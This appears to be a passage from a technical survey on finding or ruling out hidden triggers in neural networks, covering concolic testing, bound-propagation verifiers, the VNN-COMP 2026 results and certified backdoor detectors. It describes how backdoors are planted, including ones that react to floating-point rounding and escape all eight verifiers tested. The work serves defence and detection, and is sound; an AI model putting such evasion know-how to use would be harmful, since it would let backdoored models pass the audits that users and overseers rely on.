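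In the revised paper, Hong and colleagues also retest the ranking on the two-layer transformer, with a time limit of 30 minutes. The plain queue changed 56 labels out of 100. Ranking with $\alpha=0.6$ changed 60 and cut the median time from 468 to 230 seconds, not counting the time to compute the SHAP values. With influence alone ($\alpha=0$), PyCT changed 40 labels, fewer than with the plain queue. With path length alone ($\alpha=1$), it changed 60, in a median time of 239 seconds. Nearly all of the gain thus seems to come from solving short formulas first, although Hong and colleagues credit the influence estimates. SHAP may still be useful for choosing the pixel, as it was in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

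### PyCT against DeepConcolic

Two studies compared the tools on the 678-parameter MNIST network. In one, Yu and colleagues gave each tool ten minutes per image on the same 1,000 images. DeepConcolic could change every pixel a little and found adversarial examples for 7.2% of the images, in about five seconds each. PyCT succeeded on 1.8% of the images when it could change one pixel, 15.8% with up to eight and 71.1% with up to 32, but its successful attacks with the 32-pixel limit took over five minutes on average.

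In the draft by Hong and colleagues, PyCT could change up to eight pixels. It changed the label of 39 out of 99 images when it ranked the formulas by influence, and 15 when it used a plain queue. DeepConcolic succeeded on only one of 100 images when it made small changes everywhere. When it could change a limited number of pixels by any amount, it succeeded on 94, taking 38 seconds on average.

The version of DeepConcolic that seems to do better on the last figure changes many more pixels and visibly alters the digits. In their own experiments, Sun and colleagues let it change up to 100 of the 784 pixels. It also relies on a general optimiser for this kind of change, so its 94 successes are weak evidence of how well constraint solving works. The comparisons mainly show how strongly the results depend on the changes each tool is allowed to make.

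Hong and colleagues also looked for neurons that the 39 successful attacks had in common. Of the network's 4,430 neurons, 245 were among the most influential fifth of their layer in more than half of the attacks. A planted trigger could produce a similar pattern, since every image that contains it should activate the same neurons. But the draft includes no comparison with ordinary images, so these neurons may matter for recognising any digit.

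### Text and planted triggers

The transformer experiments used only images, but Yu and colleagues also tried PyCT on text. Their network, an LSTM with 53,301 parameters, classified film reviews as positive or negative. They gave it each review as 500 embeddings of 32 numbers each and let PyCT change some of these 16,000 numbers, so a changed embedding might not correspond to any word.

PyCT did not change the label of any review. In a longer experiment, Yu and colleagues gave it 12 hours for each of seven reviews. With one free number, a run through the network took about 15 minutes on average, because PyCT had to update a formula at nearly every step. For two reviews, it worked through every formula in the queue without changing the label. This does not prove that the label can't be changed, because PyCT replaces exponentials with concrete values in LSTMs too. With ten free numbers, it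 completed no runs for one of the reviews, and with 100 it completed none for any of them.

None of these studies used a network with a planted trigger, and nobody seems to have published a test of a concolic tester on one. The labels that PyCT changed are not evidence of backdoors, because small input changes can also alter the labels given by networks without backdoors. To look for a trigger, a tester would have to find one change that works on many inputs. It could put several images into the same formula, with the same unknown patch on each, but every image would add its own path condition.

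Concolic testing would have an advantage over gradient search for a sharp trigger, such as the four-token one that a single ReLU unit detects. Even if the input had none of the right tokens, the tester would record the unit as a branch and queue the formula for switching it on. If the solver could handle that formula, with an added condition that restricts the input to real tokens, its solution would contain all four tokens at once. But four words in the film-review network correspond to 128 free numbers, and PyCT could not complete a single run with 100. The largest transformer that Hong and colleagues tested has less than a thousandth as many parameters as the smallest language model that Souly and colleagues backdoored.

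## Proving bounds over whole regions of inputs

A concolic tester follows one path per run, and all but the smallest networks have too many paths to check one at a time. The leading verifiers use bound propagation. They take a region of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1% in each pixel, and calculate limits on what each layer can output for any input in that region, whichever path the input follows. If the limits on the final output rule out the bad behaviour, no input in the region causes it. If the limits are too loose to rule it out, the verifier splits the region and bounds each part separately.

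### Interval bounds

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of each unit. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight. It does the opposite for the lower bound. A ReLU then changes any negative bound to zero. The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

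In the spike network, three ReLU units produce a narrow peak of height 1 at $x=0.637$ and an output of zero almost everywhere else. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the units output at most 0.364, 0.363 and 0.362. The network adds the first and third, subtracts twice the second and divides by 0.001, so the highest output that interval bounds allow is

$$\frac{0.364-2\cdot 0+0.362}{0.001}=726.$$

The limit is correct, since the true maximum is 1, but it is far too loose to be useful. It is loose because it allows the first and third units to be at their highest while the second is at zero, even though all three depend on the same $x$. When $x=1$, the second unit outputs 0.363 and cancels the other two exactly.

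Intervals work well when each unit stays either on or off across the whole region. For $x$ between 0 and 0.6, all three units are off and the limit is exactly 0, so a few additions are enough to prove that 60% of the inputs contain no trigger.

### Straight lines around a ReLU

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose a unit's value $z$ before the ReLU lies between a negative limit $l$ and a positive limit $u$. Its output $y$ then satisfies

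$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

On a graph of $y$ against $z$, these three lines form a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. Relaxing the on/off switches of mixed-integer programming allows the same values. A linear-programming solver can use the triangle directly, but this is slow for large networks and hard to run on graphics processors.

CROWN, a bound-propagation method from 2018, keeps the upper line and replaces the two lower ones with a single line, $y\ge\alpha z$, whose slope $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. To find an upper bound on the output, it works backwards from the output, substituting a unit's upper line where the unit's weight is positive and its lower line where the weight is negative. After the last substitution, the bound is a linear function of the input, and its maximum over a box of inputs is easy to calculate.

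In the spike network, the upper lines for the first and third units are $0.364x$ and $0.362x$. The second unit has a negative weight, so its lower line applies:

$$f(x)\le 1000\,\big[\,0.364x-2\alpha(x-0.637)+0.362x\,\big].$$

With $\alpha=0$, the right-hand side has a maximum of 726, at $x=1$, which is no better than the interval bound. With $\alpha=1$, the maximum is 1,274. The best choice is $\alpha=0.363$, which makes the terms in $x$ cancel and leaves a bound of about 462 for every input.

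A later version called α-CROWN follows a gradient to find good slopes, using it to improve a proof rather than an input. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a search that stops early or gets stuck still returns a valid bound, though a looser one.

### Branch and bound

A bound of 462 is still useless for a network whose output never exceeds 1. The verifier therefore picks an undecided unit and separately analyzes the part of the region where the unit is off and the part where it is on.

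When the first spike unit is off, $x$ is at most 0.636, so the other two units are also off and the output is exactly 0. When the first unit is on, $x$ is at least 0.636. Interval bounds then still allow an output as high as 726, but the straight-line bound drops from 462 to 1.99 because the triangles of the second and third units are now very thin. A single split therefore proves that the output never exceeds 2, without examining the four activation patterns one by one.

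With one input, the verifier can simply record that $x\le 0.636$. In a larger network, "this unit is off" is a condition on a combination of many inputs, and plain CROWN cannot use it. It would set the unit's output to zero but go on bounding the other units as if the whole region were still allowed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with multipliers, one for each split. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the values of the first two spike units before the ReLU. To bound $z_2$ where the first unit is off, the method uses

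$$\max_{z_1\le 0} z_2\ \le\ \min_{\beta\ge 0}\ \max_{0\le x\le 1}\,(z_2-\beta z_1).$$

The term $-\beta z_1$ is zero or positive wherever $z_1\le 0$, so including it cannot push the bound below the true maximum. Elsewhere it lowers the score of inputs that the split has excluded. With $\beta=0$ the bound on $z_2$ is 0.363, which does not settle whether the second unit is off. But $z_2$ is always $z_1-0.001$, so with $\beta=1$ the bound is −0.001, which proves that the second unit is off. As with the slopes, every allowed multiplier gives a valid bound, and a few gradient steps find a good one.

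The multipliers also let the verifier detect parts that contain no inputs. For example, no $x$ has the first spike unit off and the second on. In that part, raising both multipliers together lowers the bound without limit, so the verifier can discard it. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these multipliers is sound and complete for ReLU networks. Once the verifier has split every undecided unit, the network is linear on each part and the bound is exact. Plain CROWN with branch and bound is not complete, because it can fail to detect that a part is empty.

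α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines the tuned slopes with the multipliers, gains much of its speed from running on graphics processors. Wang and colleagues tested the multiplier method on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 100 questions for each and a limit of one hour per question. On one of the networks, an older branch-and-bound verifier that solved a linear program for every part averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 parts per question, and ran out of time on 36% of them. The new method averaged 118 seconds and 208,000 parts, and ran out of time on 3%.

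#### Candidates and false alarms

When a bound fails to prove a part safe, the verifier can take the input that gives the worst result in the relaxed problem and run the real network on it. If the output is unsafe, the verifier stops. Otherwise, the candidate was a false alarm, and the verifier splits the part again.

On the spike network, a linear-programming solver that maximises the triangle relaxation returns $x=0.637$, the exact peak of the spike, before any splits. It also finds the trigger without splits in the version with 20 inputs, which reacts only when all 20 are within their own spikes, because the relaxation is highest when every input is 0.637. Unlike a gradient, a relaxation also depends on the weights of units that are currently off. The example is lucky, though, because with slope $\alpha=0$ the verifier's first candidate would be $x=1$, a false alarm.

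False alarms are common even in tiny networks. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with two inputs. A positive bound proves a part of the input region safe, and a negative one leaves it undecided. The whole region has a bound of −2.7, which is a false alarm. The first split gives two parts with bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, both also false alarms. Splitting both parts again proves two of the four new parts safe, leaves one undecided, and finds a real counterexample in the fourth.

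Most verifiers would check these parts in the order they created them. Fukuda and colleagues rank parts by how far the bound is below zero and how many splits produced them, since bounds are more trustworthy after many splits. In the example, their tool checks the part at −2.65 first and finds the counterexample after checking two fewer parts. It was up to 15.2 times as fast as existing tools on MNIST and up to 24.7 times as fast on CIFAR-10. If there is no counterexample, it still checks every part and completes the proof.

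#### Where it runs out of time

A complete verifier always reaches an answer if given unlimited time, but in the worst case branch and bound has to check every activation pattern. In the spike network with 20 inputs, the output never exceeds 1, but suppose an auditor asks for a proof that it never exceeds 1.5. A single spike that the verifier has not split adds up to 462 to the bound, so every part of a finished proof must have at least one split for each of the 20 spikes. If the verifier splits only first-layer units, the proof needs at least 2<sup>20</sup> parts, or about a million. This is manageable on a graphics processor and far below the 1.1 trillion patterns, but 40 inputs would need at least a trillion parts. In this network, proving the bound is therefore much harder than finding the trigger, which is no harder with 40 inputs than with one.

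On real networks, time limits leave some inputs with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 images on an MNIST classifier with five layers of 100 units. Plain CROWN proved that small changes could not alter the label for 16.0% of the images, and the method with splits did so for 69.9%. Gradient attacks put the upper limit on this share at 84.2%, so about 14% of the images remained undecided.

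Giving a verifier more time helps only up to a point. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Although their developers had trained the networks specifically to be easy to verify, 2,994 of the 60,000 questions timed out. For the smallest changes to CIFAR-10 images, making the network wider raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%.

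### Gradient attacks inside verifiers

Many verifiers begin with a quick search for a counterexample, because trying to prove a region safe is wasted effort if the search can find one. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, follows the usual order. It first searches with projected gradient descent. If this finds no counterexample, it tries to prove the region safe with CROWN and then with α-CROWN. It never splits the problem into smaller cases, so it answers "unknown" if the α-CROWN bound is too loose.

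SuperSimple's results show roughly how much each stage contributes. In the competition's main track, it found 1,007 counterexamples and produced 544 proofs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and produced 1,982 proofs. So on ordinary benchmarks, gradient search finds most of the counterexamples that any tool finds, and splitting matters mainly for proofs.

The results were very different on SoundnessBench, a benchmark of 60 questions meant to catch verifiers that wrongly declare a region safe. The α,β-CROWN team contributed the benchmark and deliberately hid counterexamples in its networks that projected gradient descent has trouble finding. SuperSimple found none of them. α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck found 39, and no other tool found more than 14.

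This is better evidence about hidden triggers than any result on ordinary images, because the benchmark is designed to make the gradient search fail and other methods still succeed. Its two weaknesses are that the winning team wrote the benchmark and that the results do not distinguish counterexamples found by splitting from those found by a stronger attack inside the same tool.

### The 2026 competition

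VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a region of inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses 150 points. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must produce it. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample in the same region.

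Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points after scaling. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that only seven tools completed that year's evaluation, on 16 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

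α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the 2026 main track, or 94%. Almost a third of the questions came from a single benchmark with very small networks, and without it the share is 91%. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
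| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Logic puzzles (sat_relu) | 100–35,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks since Reluplex, which took 50 hours on one question about them. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

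The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network, VGG16, easily, but some of the VGG16 questions allow only one pixel to change, which fixes the state of most units in advance. The traffic-sign networks, which round many of their internal values to plus or minus one, are about a hundredth of the size, and no tool proved any of their regions safe. An auditor looking for a trigger would also need much larger regions than most of these benchmarks use. One exception, cersyve, covers every possible state of a simple control system. The leading tools solved all 12 of its questions, but its networks have at most six inputs and a few thousand parameters.

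An attacker who supplies the network can also make it harder to verify. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites existing networks so that they compute the same function but have more undecided units. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 questions, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52.

#### Vision transformers

The two vision transformers have the attention layers that language models use, so verifying them requires bounds for multiplication and softmax as well as ReLU. Each has two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. The designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, with a simpler operation. In each question, each pixel could change by at most 1/255, and the tools had 100 seconds to answer. The designers had already removed images for which a gradient attack succeeded and those that a basic CROWN-like method could prove safe.

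α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 regions safe, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, which would be a remarkable advance, but there are reasons to doubt it. On a benchmark about distorted digits, eight questions had counterexamples, and ACT gave incorrect answers to seven of them. Ladner and colleagues warn that the transformer benchmark may not reveal unsound tools, because its designers removed most of the questions that had counterexamples. Until someone checks ACT's proofs independently, 123 is the safer figure.

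For transformers of this size, the best tools with few known errors prove a little over half of the regions safe, where each region covers only input changes too small to see. The smallest language model that Souly and colleagues backdoored has about 8,000 times as many parameters as these transformers.

#### Sentence classifiers

The safeNLP benchmark tests verifiers on small sentence classifiers rather than on language models. The model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, of which the benchmark uses 30, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. There are two such networks, one that recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one that recognises medical questions. The designers wrote variants of each sentence by changing characters, changing words or asking a chatbot to rephrase it. The region is the smallest box that contains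 the numbers for all the variants, and the verifier has to show that the network gives every point in the box the same label.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 questions, and SuperSimple's gradient attack alone found all 662 counterexamples. However, most points in such a box correspond to no sentence at all, so a counterexample may not be something that anyone could type. The proofs also cover only the small classifier. Sentence-BERT, the language model in the system, remains unverified, and a backdoor there could move a sentence with a trigger out of the box altogether.

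#### Logic puzzles

The sat_relu benchmark most resembles a search for a hidden trigger. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, generated 100 random logical formulas, each with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables. A formula consists of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and a solution must satisfy every clause. ReLU units can represent such clauses. If each variable is 0 or 1, ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network produces a "bad" output only for an input that solves the formula. Other units check that every input is exactly 0 or 1, since the network also accepts fractions.

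Half of the formulas have solutions and half do not, and the organisers know which. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 formulas right. A formula with 100 variables has 2<sup>100</sup> possible inputs, so a proof that no solution exists has to rule out huge numbers of them together. Tools that relied on weaker bounds did badly at such proofs. NNV, for example, found a solution to every formula that had one but proved none of the others unsolvable.

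The puzzles were a much weaker test of search. SobolBox, which samples inputs without using the weights, found solutions to 49 of the 50 solvable formulas. Random formulas with few clauses tend to have many solutions, whereas a planted trigger may respond to only one input. The benchmark therefore shows that verifiers can prove that no solution exists in small networks with tightly combined conditions, but not that they find rare inputs better than other methods do.

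### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

A verifier's proof normally applies to an ideal network that computes with exact numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation. Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but this only ensures that the proof is correct for the ideal network.

The difference usually affects only the last few digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that an attacker can make it as large as they like. Numbers in the common 32-bit format have 24 binary digits of precision, so adding 1 to 2<sup>24</sup> gives 2<sup>24</sup> again. A unit that computes 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> from left to right therefore outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. An attacker can connect such a unit to the rest of the network to create a backdoor triggered by the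 computer instead of the input. The researchers built one into an MNIST classifier, which then had an accuracy of 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

The order of operations can have the same effect. A unit that adds 512 ones, then adds 2<sup>24</sup> and finally subtracts it gives 512. If the computer adds 2<sup>24</sup> before the ones, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the result is 0. Neural network software chooses the order for speed, and the choice can depend on the processor, the library and the batch size. On a graphics processor, one of the backdoored networks had an accuracy of 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

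Szász and colleagues tested eight well-known verifiers on networks like these, including the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues and β-CROWN, the only one tested in more than one configuration. Of the four kinds of backdoor, all eight verifiers missed the one that reacted to precision and the hardest of the three that reacted to the order of operations. All eight caught the easiest of those three, because their interval calculations happened to cover the harmful result.

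If the deployed network's order of operations, precision and rounding rule are all fixed, interval bounds computed with the same steps are sound for its real outputs. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst order, which the researchers suspect is computationally intractable to find in general. Fixed-point arithmetic, which rounds more predictably, is another option. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would still concern the ideal network.

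Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides a benchmark of 912 such problems in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on it. This approach involves the same kind of floating-point formulas that make symbolic execution slow on ordinary software.

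Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a region safe while another won points for a "counterexample" just outside it. Since 2026 the input must lie strictly within the region, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the network software. If the output meets the condition exactly, the counterexample counts in full and overrides any claim that the region is safe. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result can't be used against other tools.

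Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, since a borderline counterexample may fail on a different computer. An auditor can at least run a counterexample on the system where the model will operate, but checking a proof is harder. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools either gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or reported a counterexample without supplying it. In the long term, the organisers aim to require every claim that no counterexample exists to come with a proof that a separate program can check. This would catch errors in the verifier, but a proof about exact arithmetic would still miss a backdoor that depends on rounding.

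## Proving that a network has no trigger

A robustness proof covers small changes to one image, but a trigger has to work on many images, which in one respect makes its absence easier to prove. Suppose a single pixel can take any value *p* from 0 to 1. The network puts image A in the attacker's class only if *p* is above 0.7, and image B only if *p* is below 0.3. A verifier that checks the images separately finds a successful attack on each. But no value of *p* works on both, which rules out a one-pixel trigger at that position that works on both images.

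Pham and Sun built a verifier on this idea in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022). Their verifier is the closest published tool to a solver that looks for triggers in a trained network or rules them out.

### One stamp on several images

The auditor chooses a target class, a stamp size such as 3×3 pixels, and a set of images. A 3×3 stamp fits on a 28-by-28-pixel image in 676 positions. For each position, the verifier does the following:

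1. Replace the nine pixels under the stamp with unknowns between 0 and 1, using the same unknowns for every image. All other pixels keep their values.
2. For each image, compute straight-line bounds on the network's outputs. This gives a set of linear inequalities that any stamp must satisfy to move that image into the target class.
3. Combine the inequalities for all the images and give them to the solver Gurobi.

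For $K$ images, the solver's question is

$$\exists\,\tau\in[0,1]^9:\quad C_1(\tau)\wedge C_2(\tau)\wedge\dots\wedge C_K(\tau),$$

where $C_k(\tau)$ means that the bounds for image $k$ allow the target class to win when the stamp is $\tau$. The bounds allow everything the real network can do and somewhat more. If the solver proves that there is no solution, no stamp at that position works on all $K$ images. If this happens at every position, the verifier declares the set safe.

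Often the verifier can use one image to rule out a trigger at a position without calling the solver. If the highest score that the bounds allow for the target class is below the lowest score they allow for some other class, no stamp at that position can make the network put the image in the target class. The verifier then goes on to the next position.

A solution from the solver may be a false alarm, so the verifier runs the real network on the stamped images. If the stamp fails, an optimiser adjusts it to reduce how far the target's score falls below the highest other score, summed over the images. If this fails too, the result for that position is "unknown".

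Using a finite set of images also simplifies the logic. The exact trigger question is whether there exists a trigger that works for all inputs. Wurm proves that this nesting of "for all" inside "exists" places the question in Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than the input question. With $K$ images, the "for all" becomes a list of $K$ conditions on nine unknowns.

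### From sets of five images to a success rate

A proof about five images does not rule out a trigger that fails on one of them and works on most others. Pham and Sun therefore repeat the check on many random sets. If a trigger works on a share $\theta$ of all images, it works on a whole set of $K$ with probability $\theta^K$. At most $1-\theta^K$ of the sets can then be safe. For a success rate of 90% and sets of five, the limit is

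$$1-0.9^5\approx 0.41.$$

If the verifier proves that clearly more than 41% of random sets are safe, the network has no such trigger. An "unknown" result counts as not safe, so the only error loose bounds can cause is to fail a clean network.

A sequential test decides after each set whether the evidence is sufficient. It compares the hypothesis that 41.95% of sets are safe with the hypothesis that 39.95% are, one on either side of the limit. The test keeps a running ratio of the likelihood of the results under the lower figure to their likelihood under the higher one. A safe set multiplies this ratio by 0.3995/0.4195, or about 0.952, and any other set multiplies it by 0.6005/0.5805, or about 1.034. The network passes once the ratio falls to 0.0101, which takes at least 95 sets.

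In Pham and Sun's example, a network with three layers of ten ReLU units passed for target class 0 after exactly 95 sets, so every set must have been safe. Class 2 took 188 sets. By the same arithmetic, the verifier failed to prove 55 of these safe, but the 71% it did prove safe is still far above the limit.

With these settings, a network that has a trigger for the chosen class has about a 1% chance of passing. The 1% figure strictly applies only to triggers that work on at least 90.3% of images, because a success rate of exactly 90% falls between the two hypotheses.

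A small stamp can often change the label of a single image, so few sets of one image would be safe. With sets of 100, the limit rises to 99.997%, and the test needs many more sets, each of which takes longer to check.

### Results on digit classifiers

Pham and Sun first tested 51 MNIST networks trained on clean data. Forty-five had three to five layers of 10 to 50 units, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. The other six were larger and included three convolutional networks. Each case paired one network with one of the ten classes as the target. For each case, the verifier checked the first 100 test images, except those that the network misclassified or already put in the target class. It proved 455 of the 510 cases safe, including all 60 for the larger networks. The small networks took between 14 seconds and almost six hours each, and the larger ones between six minutes and four hours.

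This result shows only that no 3×3 stamp works on every image in the set. A trigger with a 90% success rate has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of working on all of 80 random images, so a network with a typical backdoor could easily pass this check.

The sequential test is more relevant to such backdoors, but Pham and Sun ran it on only six of the small networks. The table shows what the test required and how long it took for two of them. On the larger of the two, the test had a time limit of ten hours.

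| Success rate to rule out | Images per set | Limit on safe sets | Three layers of 10 ReLU units | Five layers of 50 ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 41% | 32 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| 90% | 10 | 65% | 47 minutes | 8.2 hours |
| 80% | 5 | 67% | 56 minutes | 9.2 hours |
| 80% | 10 | 89% | 69 minutes | 10 hours |

The first row shows the best results. Three of the six networks passed for all ten classes and a fourth passed for nine. Less reliable triggers are harder to rule out because more of the sets have to be safe. The check on the largest tanh network ran for the full ten hours in every setting.

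In the smallest tanh network, the search found two stamps that nobody had planted. Each moved at least 80% of the images into one class. Pham and Sun suggest that these are universal adversarial perturbations, changes that happen to make a network misclassify many images even when it was trained without a planted trigger. A proof of absence rules out both planted and accidental triggers, so a clean network can fail the test because it has an accidental one.

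For the last experiment, Pham and Sun trained 45 networks with a white 3×3 square in one corner of 20% of the training images. The search found the exact white square in 33 of them, taking 50 seconds on average. In the other 12, the backdoor had not worked properly. Some put every image in the target class, and in the rest the square worked on fewer than 80% of images, so Pham and Sun did not run the search on them.

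The search therefore succeeded on every network with a working backdoor, but the conditions were favourable. Pham and Sun gave it only images on which the planted square worked. A white square also sets every pixel it covers to the highest permitted value, and linear solvers tend to return such extreme solutions, which may explain the exact matches. The experiment did not compare the search with Neural Cleanse or another gradient search, so it does not show that the solver was necessary.

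### What the proof assumes

The auditor has to choose the shape and size of the stamp. A larger stamp covers every trigger that fits inside it, but it also lets more pixels vary, which loosens the bounds. The target class is less of a problem, because the auditor can repeat the test for each one. To check for a trigger that works only on images of one class, the auditor can draw the sets from that class alone.

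The trigger must also look the same and sit in the same place on every image. This excludes the yellow square that Gu and colleagues used at the bottom of stop signs, because the signs appeared in different places in different photographs. The method can handle a trigger blended into the image if the auditor knows the blending proportions. Reflections are harder because the auditor would have to describe where the reflection falls in each image.

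Some triggers are hard to describe as a region of inputs. WaNet, for example, bends the whole image slightly, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) notes that such transformations do not always have a clear limit on how much they change an image. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) makes a similar point about triggers that are real objects or features of the scene. It adds that some small changes, such as a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1, should change the label.

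A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can also miss a backdoor that depends on the computer's number format. Szász and colleagues describe a possible backdoor that activates only if the top-left pixel exceeds a chosen value and the computer uses 32-bit numbers. Trying every value of that pixel in a network that computes exactly would not reveal it.

### Verifiers since 2023

Later verifiers that link several images mostly allow a different kind of change. Instead of replacing a small patch completely, they change every pixel a little and apply the same change to every image. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, write the shared change as $\delta$ and limit each of its entries to at most $\epsilon$. For each image $i$, bound propagation gives a lower limit on the margin, the lead of the correct class over another class:

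$$\text{margin}_i(\delta)\ \ge\ a_i\cdot\delta+b_i .$$

A mixed-integer solver then searches for the $\delta$ that leaves the fewest images provably correct. The problem stays manageable because the number of switches depends on how many images and classes there are, not on how many units the network has.

On one MNIST network with changes of up to 8/255, checking each image separately proved an accuracy of at least 40.7%. Requiring the same change for every image raised the proven accuracy to 52.0%. A statistical bound extends the result from the sample to all images. For the same network and changes of up to 6/255, a sample of 1,000 images gave at least 90% confidence that no shared change could push the accuracy below 84.7%.

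Zeng and colleagues also tested backdoored models. When the trigger changed each pixel by at most 5/255, provable accuracy fell sharply before the permitted change reached that size, which did not happen in a clean model. Provable accuracy did not distinguish backdoored from clean models when the trigger was an ordinary patch, which can turn a black pixel white, because the bounds become useless long before the permitted change is large enough to include the patch.

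They found a way around this if the auditor has the suspicious training data. They adversarially trained new models on that data, which seems to make a model rely even more on the trigger. The target class then stood out for its unusually high provable accuracy.

#### Splitting several copies at once

The one-pixel example shows how later tools combine images. Image A has a margin of $0.7-p$ and image B has one of $p-0.3$, and each can be negative. Their average is 0.2 for every value of *p*, so at least one margin is always positive. For real networks, a verifier looks for weights $\lambda_i\ge 0$, adding up to 1, such that

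$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(a_i\cdot\delta+b_i)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every permitted }\delta .$$

If the verifier finds these weights, no shared change can make every margin in the group negative. RACoon, described in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024), tunes the weights together with the slopes of the bounds, but it doesn't split units into their on and off cases. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) added splitting. Its tool places copies of the network side by side, one for each image, and divides the problem by which units are on in which copy.

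RABBit had 50 minutes for each group of 50 images. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 1/255, it proved a worst-case accuracy of 65.4%. Zeng and colleagues' method proved 45.4%, and α,β-CROWN proved 62.2% even though it treats every image separately. In this case, splitting contributed much more than the link between images. Across nine tests, RABBit's largest gain over the best earlier tool was 4.8 percentage points. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that RABBit is incomplete and does not scale to networks trained on very large datasets such as ImageNet.

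The latest verifier of this family, presented in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), needs no sample images. It tries to prove that for any two inputs that differ by at most $\epsilon$, the outputs differ by no more than a chosen amount. Such a proof would limit the effect of every small trigger, even one tailored to each image, but not of a conspicuous patch. The researchers tested it on 817 problems and describe this area as much less explored than ordinary robustness. Nobody seems to have published a larger-scale version of Pham and Sun's test for patches.

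### Detectors with a guarantee

Certified detectors use statistics instead of a solver. The first, *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), guarantees an alarm if a backdoor meets certain conditions. It relies on a typical trigger still working when random noise distorts the image. If such a trigger also changes the image only slightly, the noise alone will sometimes push a clean image into the target class.

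The detector takes one image from each class, adds random noise to it 1,024 times and records the share of tries on which the network chooses each class. It averages each class's share over the images and uses the largest average as the network's score. Suppose there are four classes and noise never changes the label in a clean network. Each class then has an average share of 0.25. If a backdoor causes the network to put noisy versions of the other three images in class 4 on 40% of tries, the average share of class 4 rises to (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55. To decide whether a score is high, the auditor trains up to 100 clean models on a small data set and compares their scores with the suspicious model's.

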